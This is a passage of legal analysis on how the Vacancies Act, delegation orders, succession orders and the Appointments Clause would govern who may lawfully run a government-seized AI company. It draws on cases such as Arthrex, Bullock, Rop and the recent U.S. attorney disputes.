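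Which law applies would affect how long the acting head could stay. A Deputy Secretary of Energy or Defense who took over automatically could probably run the department, and with it the company, until the Senate confirmed a new Secretary. If the President chose someone else, the Vacancies Act's time limits would apply.

If the deputy's office is also empty, a succession order determines who becomes acting head. President Obama issued the Commerce Department's order in 2012, and its General Counsel became acting Secretary when both top posts were empty in June 2013. At Defense, an order that President Trump signed in December 2020 placed the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force after the deputy. These executive orders are choices a President makes in advance under the Vacancies Act, so they cannot make an ineligible person eligible or extend the time limit, and a President can replace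 them at any time.

The Department of Energy's succession law resembles Homeland Security's because it tells the Secretary to designate who follows the deputy in the line of succession. A drafting error in the Secretary's order could therefore put the wrong person in charge of the department and the company.

None of these laws would supply the acting head in Example A. They cover a vacancy in the Secretary's office. The vacant office is the Under Secretary's, which appears to have no succession law of its own, so the Vacancies Act alone governs. If the executive order had put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the company instead, the Deputy Secretary would take over when the Secretary left.

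Example B would have no succession law unless Congress wrote one into the takeover statute. Existing departmental orders list existing posts, so they would not cover an agency that opened on 1 March.

### What to check in a succession order

Before relying on a succession order to decide who runs the company, a government lawyer should check these points:

1. **The office.** An order that covers the Secretary does not cover an Under Secretary. The lawyer should start from the office that legally controls the company.
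2. **The legal basis.** An order under the Vacancies Act carries that Act's limits on eligibility and time. An order under a department's own statute carries whatever limits that statute contains.
3. **The event.** The order may treat a resignation, a firing, an illness and a disaster differently. McAleenan's claim failed because the department followed the list for the wrong event.
4. **The current text.** The lawyer should read the latest signed version with every annex and every executive order it refers to, and should not rely on a covering memo that describes it.
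5. **The signature.** Whoever signed the order must have held the power to do so on that date. If an acting official signed it, the lawyer should trace that person's authority back to the last confirmed officer.
6. **The people on the list.** Some posts will be vacant, and some will have only an acting occupant. The Homeland Security order skipped acting occupants, which is why the line reached Krebs.

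The lawyer should finish this work before the vacancy arises, because a sitting Secretary can correct a mistake with one signature, but an acting successor may have no power to do so.

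## Running the company by delegation instead of an acting appointment

The government could also run the company without an acting head. In Example A, the Secretary of Commerce would sign an order giving the absent Under Secretary's powers to another official, who would use a title such as "performing the duties of the Under Secretary". The executive branch does not consider such a delegate an acting official, so in its view the Vacancies Act's limits do not apply. The delegate could be new to the department, stay for years, and remain in charge while the Senate considered his or her nomination.

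*Agency Vacancy ‘Loophole’ Ruling Could Echo Across Government* (Handler, 2022) described such delegation as a workaround the government often uses to keep agencies running. The legal basis is usually the department's general power to delegate. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually presume that an official may delegate duties to subordinates when a statute does not mention delegation.

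A delegate cannot do everything that an acting official could, because some duties belong to the officeholder alone.

### Which duties are exclusive

Under section 3348(a)(2), a duty is exclusive if a statute or regulation establishes it and requires it "to be performed by the applicable officer (and only that officer)". If anyone but the agency head performs such a duty while the office has no lawful acting official, the act has no legal force.

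A duty that a regulation assigns to one officer alone counts as exclusive if the regulation was in force at any time in the 180 days before the vacancy. GAO says Congress wanted to stop agencies from removing an empty office's exclusive duties by rewriting regulations after the officer leaves. In Example A, the 180 days run from 2 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. If a Commerce Department regulation in force in January let only the Under Secretary approve model releases, the department could not make that duty delegable by repealing the regulation in March. A regulation first issued in March would not create an exclusive duty for this vacancy.

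Congress occasionally makes a duty exclusive expressly. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Director's power to issue certain subpoenas "may not be delegated" under the statute. Courts have also inferred exclusivity where a statute lets only certain officials share a power. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that only the Attorney General or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General could authorise wiretap applications.

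In *Crawford-Hall v. United States* (2019), a dispute over tribal land, a trial court relied on a much smaller clue. An Interior Department regulation let either an Assistant Secretary or a deputy decide certain appeals. A losing party could appeal again from a deputy's decision, but the Assistant Secretary's was final. The deputy in that case had issued a final decision after his 210 days as acting Assistant Secretary ran out. From this difference in appeal rights, the court concluded that only the Assistant Secretary could make final decisions, although the regulation did not prohibit delegation.

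Most statutes contain no such clue. They give a duty to a named officer in one provision and let the department head reassign duties generally in another. Courts disagree about whether such a duty is exclusive to that officer.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a duty is exclusive only if the law prevents the officer from delegating it. The D.C. Circuit appeared to take this view in *Guedes v. ATF* (2019), the case about Matthew Whitaker's bump stock rule. On this reasoning, section 3348 did not cover the power to issue the rule because an Attorney General could have delegated it, whether or not one actually had.

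The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, defended the narrow reading at greater length in *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc.* (2022). Arthrex had lost a dispute over a patent on a surgical device and asked the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office to rehear it. The Director and Deputy Director positions were both vacant, so under a standing order for that situation, the Commissioner for Patents was performing the Director's "non-exclusive functions and duties". He denied the request on his 268th day of doing the Director's work, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Circuit Holds That Delegation of Director Review in PTAB Proceedings*.

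Arthrex argued that the Commissioner did not qualify as an acting official under the Vacancies Act. The court held that he did not need to, because the Director could delegate decisions on rehearing and the Act applied only to duties that nobody could delegate. The court admitted that this made the Act's scope "vanishingly small". But IPWatchdog's *In Arthrex II, CAFC Rejects Arthrex’s Constitutional and FVRA Arguments* (2022) reported that a ruling for Arthrex would have called into question 668,000 patents from the previous decade, all signed by an official filling in for the Director.

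Arthrex told the Supreme Court in its *Reply for Petitioner* (2023) that the decision "effectively reads the FVRA out of the U.S. Code" because Congress almost never forbids delegation. The Court declined to hear the case. The Third and Ninth Circuits have since interpreted section 3348 in much the same way, as have the Justice Department and GAO.

### The broad reading

Several trial judges have held that a duty is exclusive if a statute or regulation assigns it to only one office, even if the officer could have delegated it. Judge Randolph Moss took this view in *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020). He reasoned that if only non-delegable duties counted as exclusive, a general delegation statute would "negate" the Act's penalties, although Congress had passed the Act to stop agencies from relying on such statutes.

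A California judge reached the same result from the wording in *Behring Regional Center v. Wolf* (2021), the case about investor visas. A regulation gave the power to one named officer and mentioned nobody else, and the definition required nothing more. The judge saw no reason to consult "a second, additional statute" to decide whether the officer could have delegated the power.

Under the broad reading, an agency can still delegate a good deal, but it has to plan ahead. A duty is not exclusive if a statute, or an agency regulation in place before the vacancy, assigns it to more than one official. Judge D. Michael Fisher of the Third Circuit argued similarly in a separate opinion in 2022 that a duty should fall outside the definition only if somebody had actually delegated it.

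The text partly supports both readings. An officer who may delegate a duty is hardly "required" to be the only one who performs it, which favours the narrow reading. But the 180-day rule fits the broad reading better, because Congress would have had little reason to worry about agencies rewriting their regulations if a general delegation statute already made most duties non-exclusive. The narrow reading has done better on appeal, so an administration could expect to win eventually. It might first lose before a trial judge, particularly in Washington, where three judges have treated the relevant remarks in *Guedes* as unnecessary to the result and therefore not binding.

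### William Perry Pendley at the Bureau of Land Management

William Perry Pendley ran the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management, which manages about 245 million acres of public land, for more than a year by delegation. The bureau's director needs Senate confirmation, but the department had been assigning the director's duties through short-term orders, issuing 32 over three years. Pendley took over on 29 July 2019, according to The Daily Beast's *Montana Judge Boots Acting Bureau of Land Management Director*, and Interior Secretary David Bernhardt extended his authority several times.

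In May 2020 the department stopped relying on extensions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana recounts in *Bullock et al v. Bureau of Land Management et al* (2020) that Pendley signed a memo that named him first assistant and gave him "the authority to perform all duties and responsibilities of the Director". Casey Hammond, the official who approved the memo, was also filling in as an Assistant Secretary by delegation.

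President Trump nominated Pendley for the permanent post on 30 June 2020, and Pendley stayed in charge. The next month, Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, and the Montana Department of Natural Resources and Conservation sued. They argued in their *Complaint* (2020) that the nomination made his service illegal for an additional reason, because the Act bars most nominees for a post from serving in it as acting officials.

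The government replied that Pendley was not an acting director and was only using delegated powers. Some of the orders contained a standard sentence withholding any duty that the law reserved to the director. Chief Judge Brian Morris rejected this argument, partly because officials had repeatedly presented Pendley to the public as the acting director. He wrote that the government could not use "a matryoshka doll of delegated authorities" to protect unconstitutional temporary appointments. On 25 September 2020 he ruled that Pendley had served unlawfully for 424 days, and gave both sides ten days to brief him on which of Pendley's orders to set aside. HuffPost pointed out that the ruling invited challenges to every decision the bureau had made since July 2019.

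According to PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, the Interior Secretary had also chosen leaders for the National Park Service and the office that regulates surface mining without following the Act.

*Bullock* is one trial court's decision, and Judge Morris did not expressly base it on section 3347, the exclusivity rule. But an administration that kept renewing a delegate's authority to run an AI company would create a record similar to the one in *Bullock*. Press releases and letters that called the delegate the "acting" head would make that record worse for the administration.

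### Giving one person the whole office

The U.S. attorney cases supplied the textual argument that *Bullock* lacked. Under section 3347, a general power to delegate cannot authorise acting service. The argument is that if an agency head uses such a power to give one person the entire job, that person is an acting official whatever their title.

Attorney General Bondi named Alina Habba, Sigal Chattah and John Sarcone first assistants and also appointed each a special attorney who could conduct any legal proceeding that a U.S. attorney may conduct. The Justice Department argued that the special attorney appointment alone let them run their offices. The Third, Ninth and Second Circuits rejected that argument.

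The New Jersey case, the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Julien Giraud, Jr* (2025), came first. The court found that Bondi had tried to give Habba "the full panoply of powers of a U.S. Attorney", which the exclusivity rule "plainly prohibited" (quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The Cato Institute's *United States v. Giraud* summarises a brief that made the same argument against Habba. If the Attorney General could delegate everything to one person, she could create an acting officer in all but name and ignore the Act's time limits.

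In the Nevada case, Miller noted that Chattah's order lacked the standard sentence about exclusive duties that the government had tried in *Bullock*. The Justice Department had also insisted that a U.S. attorney has no exclusive duties. That position hurt its case because it meant Chattah held every power of an acting U.S. attorney. On that view, the Act would only have stopped her from using the title.

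Under the Second Circuit's test, a delegation is unlawful if it is so comprehensive that the recipient "functionally occupies the vacant office". Judge Calabresi called such a person "an acting officer by another name". He reasoned that if such delegations were lawful, someone the Senate had never confirmed for any post could run a U.S. attorney's office for an entire presidential term.

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had made a similar objection in 1977, under the old Vacancies Act. He thought it would be "a patent circumvention" of the law to give an acting official whose time had expired the same duties back through another position.

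In *Arthrex*, the Federal Circuit had applied the definition of exclusive duties to section 3347 as well as section 3348. All three courts responded that Congress had limited the definition to section 3348 with the words "in this section". The Ninth Circuit could therefore keep its narrow reading of section 3348 and still rule against Chattah under section 3347.

None of the three courts decided how much an agency may delegate short of the whole office. Miller's opinion only forbids giving all the functions to one person. The Second Circuit said agency heads may still delegate "a vast universe of delegable functions" and suggested that Sarcone could perhaps have received a narrow delegation to handle the two investigations at issue.

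Two trial judges considered intermediate arrangements earlier in 2026. In New Mexico, a judge rejected an order that merely named an official as first assistant, but accepted a later one that delegated only the office's non-exclusive functions. In New Jersey, the Justice Department split the office among three officials after Habba's departure. The judge held that this "triumvirate" was also unlawful because its members were together doing the whole job. These decisions are hard to reconcile if a U.S. attorney has few or no exclusive duties, since delegating all the non-exclusive functions then covers almost the whole job.

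### The government's reply

The Justice Department contends that section 3347 restricts only the appointment of an "acting official", and that a delegate is not one. Judge Park agreed in his dissent in the New York case. An acting official receives every power of the office, including the exclusive ones, while a delegate's authority can be challenged one power at a time. Sarcone had already faced one such challenge, in which a judge ruled in January 2026 that Bondi could not delegate to him a U.S. attorney's power to authorise a request for tax-return information.

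Park also relied on section 3348, which reserves an office's exclusive duties to the agency head when the office has no acting official. This implies that other people may perform the remaining duties. The Senate committee wrote in 1998 that delegable functions "could still be performed by other officers or employees". GAO accepted this in 2008, when it found no violation after a principal deputy performed the duties of the vacant top post at the Office of Legal Counsel.

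Park thought that even the dispute over Bill Lann Lee supported the government's position, because the Attorney General had designated Lee "to act as" head of the Civil Rights Division. In Park's view, Congress banned using delegation to create acting officials but did not restrict other delegations.

That distinction depends too much on the title. Senators complained that people they had not confirmed were running important offices for years, and an agency could continue the practice by dropping the word "acting". The committee's remark about "other officers or employees" does not settle the question either, because it is consistent with dividing an office's work among several people.

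Park's objection that the courts have not provided a workable test is harder to answer. He asked whether Sarcone would still have been a de facto U.S. attorney if Bondi had withheld a handful of cases from him, and the majority did not say. An agency that wants to comply therefore has to guess how much authority to withhold from a delegate.

In the second question of petition No. 26-348, Sauer and colleagues ask the Supreme Court whether section 3347 prohibits delegating all the duties that are "not exclusive to the vacant office" to someone who is not a lawful acting officer. They assume that exclusive duties would remain with the vacant office, but the government identified none in either the Nevada or the New York case. The conflict with *Arthrex* gives the Court a reason for review that it did not have when it declined to hear Arthrex's case in 2023. On 11 September the Second Circuit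 put its judgment on hold but refused to lift Sarcone's disqualification from the investigations.

### Delegation in Example A

An administration could make good use of delegation in Example A. The power to run the company comes from an executive order dated 1 March, not from a statute that names the Under Secretary or a regulation in force before the vacancy. Taken literally, the definition of exclusive duties therefore covers no decision about the company, on either the narrow or the broad reading. The government might trace the order to a statute such as the Defense Production Act, but that statute gives its powers to the President, not the Under Secretary.

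Section 3347 is also less of an obstacle here than in the U.S. attorney cases, because the Under Secretary directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology as well. An official given only the powers over the company would hold only part of the office. The Secretary could keep the rest or assign it to someone else, although the New Jersey ruling is a warning against dividing the entire office among delegates.

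The Secretary could delegate the running of the company to its former chief executive, who is ineligible to be acting Under Secretary. The department would first have to hire the executive, and the Constitution might require a more formal appointment for someone with that much authority. Under the Vacancies Act, however, delegation would be safer than making the executive first assistant after the vacancy.

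The Secretary can delegate only powers that the Secretary holds. If the executive order gave control of the company to the Under Secretary alone, a court could find that the Secretary had nothing to delegate. In March 2026, a federal judge in Washington rejected a delegation at the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded broadcasters, because the relevant statute let only the Secretary of State make that delegation. The President can avoid the problem in Example A by stating in the order that the Secretary may exercise the powers and reassign them.

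### Delegation in Example B

The Administrator's whole job in Example B is to run the company, so a delegate who ran it would probably hold the whole office. Three appeals courts would treat that as unlawful acting service, if section 3347 covers an office that no one has held. A more basic problem is that a standalone agency has no Administrator on its first day, and the Administrator would normally be the person who delegates.

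Delegation is possible if Congress places the agency inside the Commerce Department and lets the Secretary reassign the Administrator's functions. The table covers a case in which Congress has done both and the Act's definition of exclusive duties applies to the new office. The statutory wording is invented. Model weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

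| Decision | What the takeover statute provides | Could a delegate decide on the narrow reading? | Could a delegate decide on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | The Administrator must approve it and may not delegate the approval | No | No |
| Release a model | The Administrator decides, with no mention of delegation | Yes | No |
| Grant access to model weights | The Administrator or a designee decides | Yes | Yes |
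| Sign a defence contract | No official is named | Yes | Yes |

A "No" in the table means that the Secretary of Commerce must make the decision personally. In Example A, a delegate could probably make all four decisions on either reading, because those decisions depend on the executive order.

Releasing a model is the decision most likely to lead to a lawsuit whose outcome depends on whether the court adopts the narrow or the broad reading. A company in San Francisco would sue in the Ninth Circuit, which favours the narrow reading, while a challenger in Washington might get a trial judge who prefers the broad one. Appeals in federal contract disputes usually go to the Federal Circuit, where *Arthrex* would help the government.

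The Secretary should not give one person every power that the table lists as delegable. The safest arrangement would be for the Secretary to approve training runs and releases personally, and to give named officials specific authority over weights and contracts. That would take much of the Secretary's time, but a challenger would have little basis for arguing that any of those officials had become the Administrator.

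## Whether the Constitution limits long acting service

An acting head who meets every requirement of the Vacancies Act could still be serving unlawfully, because Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. The Appointments Clause requires Senate confirmation for principal officers and does not mention acting officers. Courts have still accepted them, relying mainly on an 1898 Supreme Court decision about pay for a missionary who had temporarily filled in for a consul.

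### The missionary in charge of a consulate

In June 1892 Sempronius Boyd, the American minister and consul-general in Siam (now Thailand), was so ill that he expected to die. The President gave him leave, but the vice-consul who would normally have replaced him was still in the United States. Boyd therefore asked Lewis Eaton, a missionary in Bangkok, to take over, and swore him in as vice-consul-general. Eaton ran the post with the State Department's approval for about ten months, from 12 July 1892 until the vice-consul took up his duties the following May.

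Boyd and Eaton both sued for the salary. The government argued that Eaton's appointment was unconstitutional because the Appointments Clause lists consuls among the officers who need Senate confirmation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. Eaton* (1898). It held that a subordinate who does a superior's job "for a limited time and under special and temporary conditions" does not become the superior. Eaton had been an inferior officer throughout, so Congress could dispense with Senate confirmation. The Court added that the government's view would prevent any subordinate from ever doing a superior's work, whatever the emergency.

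Lawyers still disagree about how far the decision extends. Boyd was away but still held his office, and the Congressional Research Service cites scholars who would limit the ruling to temporary absences for that reason. The opinion itself is evidence against that limit, because the Supreme Court described the rules on vice-consuls as a way to keep consulates running through absence, sickness and even the gap after a consul's death. Most later courts have applied *Eaton* to real vacancies. But the justices did not explain how long "a limited time" could be, and they did not need to because the service in that case lasted ten months.

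### Justice Thomas's objection

The Supreme Court came close to the question again in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the case about nominees who serve as acting officials. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority's reading of the Vacancies Act but questioned the Act's constitutionality in a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

Thomas argued that when the President "directs" someone to act in an office, he appoints that person. This is allowed for inferior officers, whom the President may appoint alone if Congress agrees, but it raises "grave constitutional concerns" for principal officers. Thomas thought the labor board's general counsel was probably a principal officer, because the general counsel has the final say over which cases to prosecute. He did not think the Senate's consent to the Act resolved the problem, because the Appointments Clause protects individual liberty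 rather than senators' privileges.

Thomas thought *Eaton* did not justify Lafe Solomon's service, because Solomon had performed all the duties of an office with a four-year term for more than three years, and nothing about that was special or temporary. No other justice joined the opinion. Thomas predicted that courts would eventually have to decide whether an unconfirmed person may act as a principal officer, and several courts had to decide that question within two years.

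### The constitutional case against Matthew Whitaker

The Attorney General answers only to the President and is plainly a principal officer. When President Trump made Matthew Whitaker acting Attorney General in November 2018, critics objected that only someone the Senate had confirmed could run the Justice Department, even briefly. Neal Katyal, a former acting Solicitor General, and the lawyer George Conway made this argument in the *New York Times* the day after the appointment. The Senate had once confirmed Whitaker as a U.S. attorney in Iowa, but he had left that post in 2009. *Motion of Thomas C. Goldstein for Appointment as Amicus Curiae* (Goldstein 2018) asked the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance to consider whether the appointment was lawful.

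The critics' rule works best for deputies. Senators who confirm a Deputy Secretary of Defense know that the deputy stands in for the Secretary, so acting service is part of the job they approved. The rule is less convincing for other confirmed officials who are eligible under the Vacancies Act. A senator who voted to confirm an ambassador to Norway was not considering whether that person could run the Justice Department or an AI company.

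The Office of Legal Counsel answered the critics by citing early law and practice. The 1792 law on vacancies let the President choose "any person or persons", whether or not the Senate had confirmed them. In February 1809 Thomas Jefferson put the War Department's chief clerk, John Smith, in charge of the department. The office found more than 160 later cases before the Civil War in which someone without Senate confirmation temporarily ran a Cabinet department. On his first day as President, Andrew Jackson put Alexander Hamilton's son James, who apparently held no federal post, in charge of the State Department until the new Secretary arrived three weeks later. President Buchanan told Congress in 1861 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever questioned the practice.

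This is strong evidence about who may act, but much weaker evidence about how long they may serve. Asbury Dickins, a chief clerk, ran the Treasury or the State Department 18 times between 1829 and 1836, for a total of 359 days, or about 20 days at a time. John Boyle, chief clerk of the Navy, filled in for the Secretary 13 times, for an average of 36 days each. In 1857 the Court of Claims accepted Boyle's service, reasoning that an acting Secretary held a separate, temporary and therefore inferior office. Neither record suggests that anyone expected a clerk to run a department for two years.

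The office also pointed out that the critics' rule would invalidate many other arrangements, since about a dozen statutes let unconfirmed deputies or other staff act as agency heads. In the 2017 dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an unconfirmed deputy, Leandra English, claimed to be the acting director, and neither the parties nor the judges suggested that the Constitution disqualified her.

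In reply to Thomas, the office noted that Whitaker had served for only a week and that his authority would lapse if the President nominated nobody. It repeated its 1977 advice that acting service should not continue "beyond a reasonable time". That advice helped to defend Whitaker, but an opponent could also quote it against an acting head who had served much longer.

Scholars writing for Just Security called the constitutional question "genuinely difficult", but most judges did not find it difficult. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fourth Circuit upheld Whitaker's service in *United States v. Smith* (2020), citing *Eaton* and "centuries of unbroken historical practice", and several other courts agreed. The main exception was a federal judge in North Carolina, who was "inclined to agree" with a challenger in *Patrick v. Whitaker* (2019) but dismissed the case because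 the challenger had no standing to sue. Whitaker left office after about three months, so none of these courts had to decide when acting service becomes too long.

### Edward DeMarco's four years in charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best test of a long acting appointment comes from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which was running two nationally important companies at the time. Its director resigned in August 2009, and President Obama named one of the deputy directors, Edward DeMarco, as acting director. Obama nominated a permanent director in November 2010, but the Senate returned the nomination the next month. He did not nominate anyone else until May 2013, when he chose Melvin Watt. The Senate confirmed Watt that December, and DeMarco remained acting director until Watt took office in January 2014.

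In August 2012, three years into the job, DeMarco signed an agreement that gave the Treasury nearly all of the companies' future profits. Shareholders sued to undo it. They accepted that DeMarco's appointment had been valid but argued that his service had since become unconstitutional.

The Sixth Circuit rejected that claim by two votes to one in *Rop v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2022). The trial judge had thought that courts could not decide how long is "too long" because it was a political question. Judge Julia Gibbons, writing for the majority, held that a court could decide it, because the only issue was whether DeMarco was serving lawfully on the day he signed.

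Gibbons then held that he was. Under *Eaton*, someone who fills in for a principal officer is an inferior officer. Congress had let the President alone choose the acting director, and Obama had followed the statute. DeMarco's service counted as temporary because it would end when a successor took office. On this reasoning, almost any acting service is temporary, however long it lasts, if the law provides for a successor.

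The shareholders had proposed a limit of about two years, the longest that a recess appointment can last. Gibbons called it arbitrary to apply that limit to acting officials. Recess appointments exist because the Senate is away, so it makes sense for them to expire after it returns, whereas a vacancy can arise at any time and last for any period. She also refused to enforce the Justice Department's "reasonable time" standard, which was only internal advice. Congress had changed the statutory limit several times since 1795, and Gibbons concluded from this that the choice of limit belonged to Congress.

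One part of her reasoning would not apply to every takeover. The housing agency's statute provides for an acting director after a death, resignation, sickness or absence, but does not mention a firing. Gibbons thought this reduced the danger that a President would fire the director and leave an acting one in place indefinitely. The executive branch reads the Vacancies Act to cover firings, so the Act would not offer the same reassurance if the President had fired the Under Secretary, although it does set time limits.

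Judge Amul Thapar dissented. He accepted acting service as a narrow exception to the Appointments Clause and offered three ways to measure it:

- **Six months.** Congress set this limit in 1795, and Thapar contended that it did not expressly authorise anything longer until 1998. He would allow more time only in conditions like those in *Eaton*.
- **The life of the current Senate.** An acting official could serve until the Senate in office at the start of the service expired, which might be two years away or one day. Otherwise a President could always use an acting official to avoid the time limit on recess appointments.
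- **A reasonable time.** The Justice Department's 1977 advice lists six factors, including the acting officer's duties, the cause of the vacancy and whether the President has nominated anyone. Thapar distrusted this test because a nervous judge could use it to avoid ruling against the government.

Thapar thought DeMarco failed all three. DeMarco had served for three years when he signed the agreement, the 2009 Senate's term had ended in January 2011, and the only nomination in that period had been pending for about a month. Thapar added that a failed nomination should not restart the constitutional time limit, because a President could then keep a favourite in charge by "sending a stream of unconfirmable nominees to the Senate".

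The six-month rule has the clearest historical origin, but history supports it less firmly than Thapar suggested. Congress set no limit in 1792, and in 1988 it suspended the limit while a nomination was pending, so an acting official could serve well past six months. Thapar's objection to the majority's reasoning is stronger. If Congress may let an acting official serve until a successor arrives, and the President never nominates one, the two branches have together removed the Senate confirmation requirement for that office.

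A year earlier, in *Bhatti v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2021), the Eighth Circuit had dismissed the same challenge to DeMarco without deciding whether he had overstayed. Judge Duane Benton held that the shareholders would get no relief even if DeMarco had overstayed. DeMarco's appointment was valid when he took over, so the court applied an old doctrine that protects the acts of officials whose title later proves defective. Confirmed directors had also ratified the agreement. Thapar thought the doctrine was unavailable because the Supreme Court had ruled it out for timely Appointments Clause challenges in 1995 and again in 2018.

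The shareholders' best precedent for a time limit was much older. In 1973 President Nixon put Howard Phillips in charge of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that Nixon wanted to dismantle, and did not nominate anyone. No statute clearly authorised the choice, so the government relied on an inherent presidential power. In *Williams v. Phillips* (1973), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a ruling against Phillips. The judges wrote that even if the power existed, it would not cover four and a half months without a nomination. The government conceded that a President could not use an acting officer indefinitely.

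*Williams* shows that a court may find acting service too long within months, but the President in that case acted without authority from Congress. A statute authorized DeMarco's service, as the Vacancies Act would for an acting head serving under it. *Williams* would be far more useful against an acting Administrator in Example B whose only authority was the President's claimed inherent power.

### Recess appointments as the alternative

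A recess appointment avoids the problem because the Constitution expressly allows it. The appointee holds the office, so the service does not have to be special and temporary, and the Vacancies Act's rules on eligibility and time do not apply. In Example A, the President could even appoint the developer's chief executive. An appointment made during a long enough Senate recess in August 2027 would last until the end of the Senate's 2028 session, probably in early January 2029.

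Recess appointments require a recess, which is now harder to get. SCOTUSblog notes that in the founding era Congress would leave the Capitol for months at a time. Modern senators often avoid a formal recess by holding pro forma sessions every few days, in which one senator opens and closes the chamber, sometimes within a minute. In January 2012 President Obama treated a period of such sessions as a recess and appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board. Noel Canning, a bottling company that had lost a case before the board, argued that the appointments were invalid.

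The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) that President Obama's recess appointments to the National Labor Relations Board were invalid. The majority held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided its rules would let it do business. Obama had therefore made the appointments during a three-day break, which was too short, as any break of less than ten days normally will be. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues would have gone further and allowed recess appointments only for vacancies that arise during the recess itself. Under that rule, the President could not use a recess appointment to replace an official who resigned on 1 March 2027 if the Senate was in session that day.

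The House can also prevent a recess, because neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent. If the two chambers disagree about when to adjourn, the Constitution lets the President adjourn them, but no President has done so.

In November 2024, as President-elect, Trump demanded that the Senate's next Republican leader accept recess appointments. The Senate still held pro forma sessions throughout its August 2025 break. That autumn, Republicans instead changed the chamber's procedures to let it confirm large groups of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. A government should not plan a takeover around a recess appointment unless the leaders of both chambers have agreed to a long enough break.

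### What a challenger could argue in Example A

A company challenging its acting head on constitutional grounds would first have to address the rank of the vacant office. The Secretary of Commerce supervises the Under Secretary, and an officer with a superior other than the President is normally an inferior officer. Even Thomas saw no constitutional problem with letting the President alone choose who acts in an inferior office. If the Secretary can overrule the Under Secretary's decisions about the company, the length of acting service probably does not matter under the Appointments Clause.

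The executive order could change that if it gave the Under Secretary the final word on training runs and model releases, with no review by the Secretary. The company could then argue that the job had become a principal office. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that patent judges had more power than inferior officers may have, because no superior could review their decisions. The President can avoid this argument by stating in the order that the Secretary may review and reverse any of the Under Secretary's decisions.

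The table applies each proposed limit to an acting head who takes over on 1 March 2027, assuming that the order does not include that safeguard and that a court treats the office as a principal office.

| Proposed limit on acting service | Who proposed it | When it would expire in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Thapar | About 1 September 2027 |
| The life of the Senate in office when service began | Thapar | 3 January 2029 |
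| About two years | The shareholders in *Rop* | About 1 March 2029 |
| A reasonable time | The Justice Department, in 1977 | It depends on the circumstances |
| Whatever Congress allows | Gibbons | 1 August 2029, after two failed nominations, or later under a new President |

**In month 6 (August 2027)**, an argument that the acting official has served too long would almost certainly fail, because even Thapar's strictest test allows six months. The company could cite *Williams*, because the President nominates nobody until 20 September in the earlier timetable, but here Congress has expressly authorised 210 days.

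The company would do better to attack the acting head's status. It could repeat the critics' argument that an unconfirmed official may not act as a principal officer, although that argument failed repeatedly against Whitaker. If a manager below the Secretary hired the deputy, who then took over automatically, the company could also argue that nobody with the power to appoint an officer had ever chosen the acting head.

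The Congressional Research Service considers automatic succession a weak point in the usual defence of acting service. The government could answer with *Fortin v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2024), in which the Sixth Circuit held that acting service only adds duties to an existing job and is not an appointment. That answer is weaker if the existing job was not an office. The Secretary of Commerce can remove the doubt by formally appointing the deputy before the vacancy.

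**Month 29 (July 2029)** is the last month of the 884 days that the Vacancies Act allows in the earlier timetable, and every fixed limit in the table has passed. The company could point out that the acting head had served almost three times as long as Eaton, with no nomination pending for most of that time. If the President had made both nominations just before a deadline, the company could call this the abuse Thapar warned about. It could also quote the Justice Department's view that acting service must end within a reasonable time.

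The company would still probably lose in a lower court. In *Rop*, the Sixth Circuit accepted three years of acting service with a single failed nomination, under a statute with no time limit. An acting head in Example A would have served for less time, under a statute with time limits, and with two nominations. But *Rop* binds only the federal courts of Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and a company in San Francisco would not sue there. The Supreme Court has never approved an acting principal officer who served for close to 29 months, and Justice Thomas has already signalled that he would side with the company.

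An administration could try to avoid Thapar's six-month limit by changing the acting head every few months. He measured the six months from when the acting officer first filled the vacancy, so a new person might get another six months. A court that adopted his limit to protect Senate confirmation would have good reason to count the whole vacancy instead, as the Vacancies Act does.

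## What happens when an acting head serves unlawfully

If the acting head of a seized AI company served unlawfully, the Vacancies Act makes some of that person's decisions void, and no one can approve them later. Many other decisions stand unless someone sues, and a lawful official can often approve them before a court rules. No court could reverse some acts, such as releasing a model that the public has already downloaded.

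### Decisions with no force or effect

Under section 3348(d), if someone performs an exclusive duty of a vacant office without lawful authority, the action "shall have no force or effect" and "may not be ratified". The Congressional Research Service explains that such an act is void from the beginning. Outside the Vacancies Act, courts may treat an unlawful agency act as voidable, meaning it can be challenged but also repaired. The government can defend a voidable act, but not a void one, by showing that the defect did no harm, by invoking the doctrine that protects officials whose title later proves faulty, or by having a lawful official ratify it.

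Congress banned ratification because of the appeals court ruling in *Doolin Security Savings Bank v. Office of Thrift Supervision*. An acting director of the office, which regulated savings banks, had served for about four years and begun a case against Doolin. A later acting director issued the final order. The D.C. Circuit treated that order as a ratification, so it never decided whether the first acting director had served lawfully. The Senate committee complained in 1998 that this approach would make enforcement "a nullity in many instances".

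The ban does not stop an agency from reconsidering the matter. In a 2022 case about the National Park Service, a trial judge held that the Act forbids a statement that "merely adopts an earlier action in identical form". The same judge accepted a later rule that reached a similar conclusion after fresh deliberation. A new decision presumably takes effect only from its own date. If an unlawful acting head issued an order in March and a lawful one reissued it in June, the government would struggle to punish a company for disobeying the order in April.

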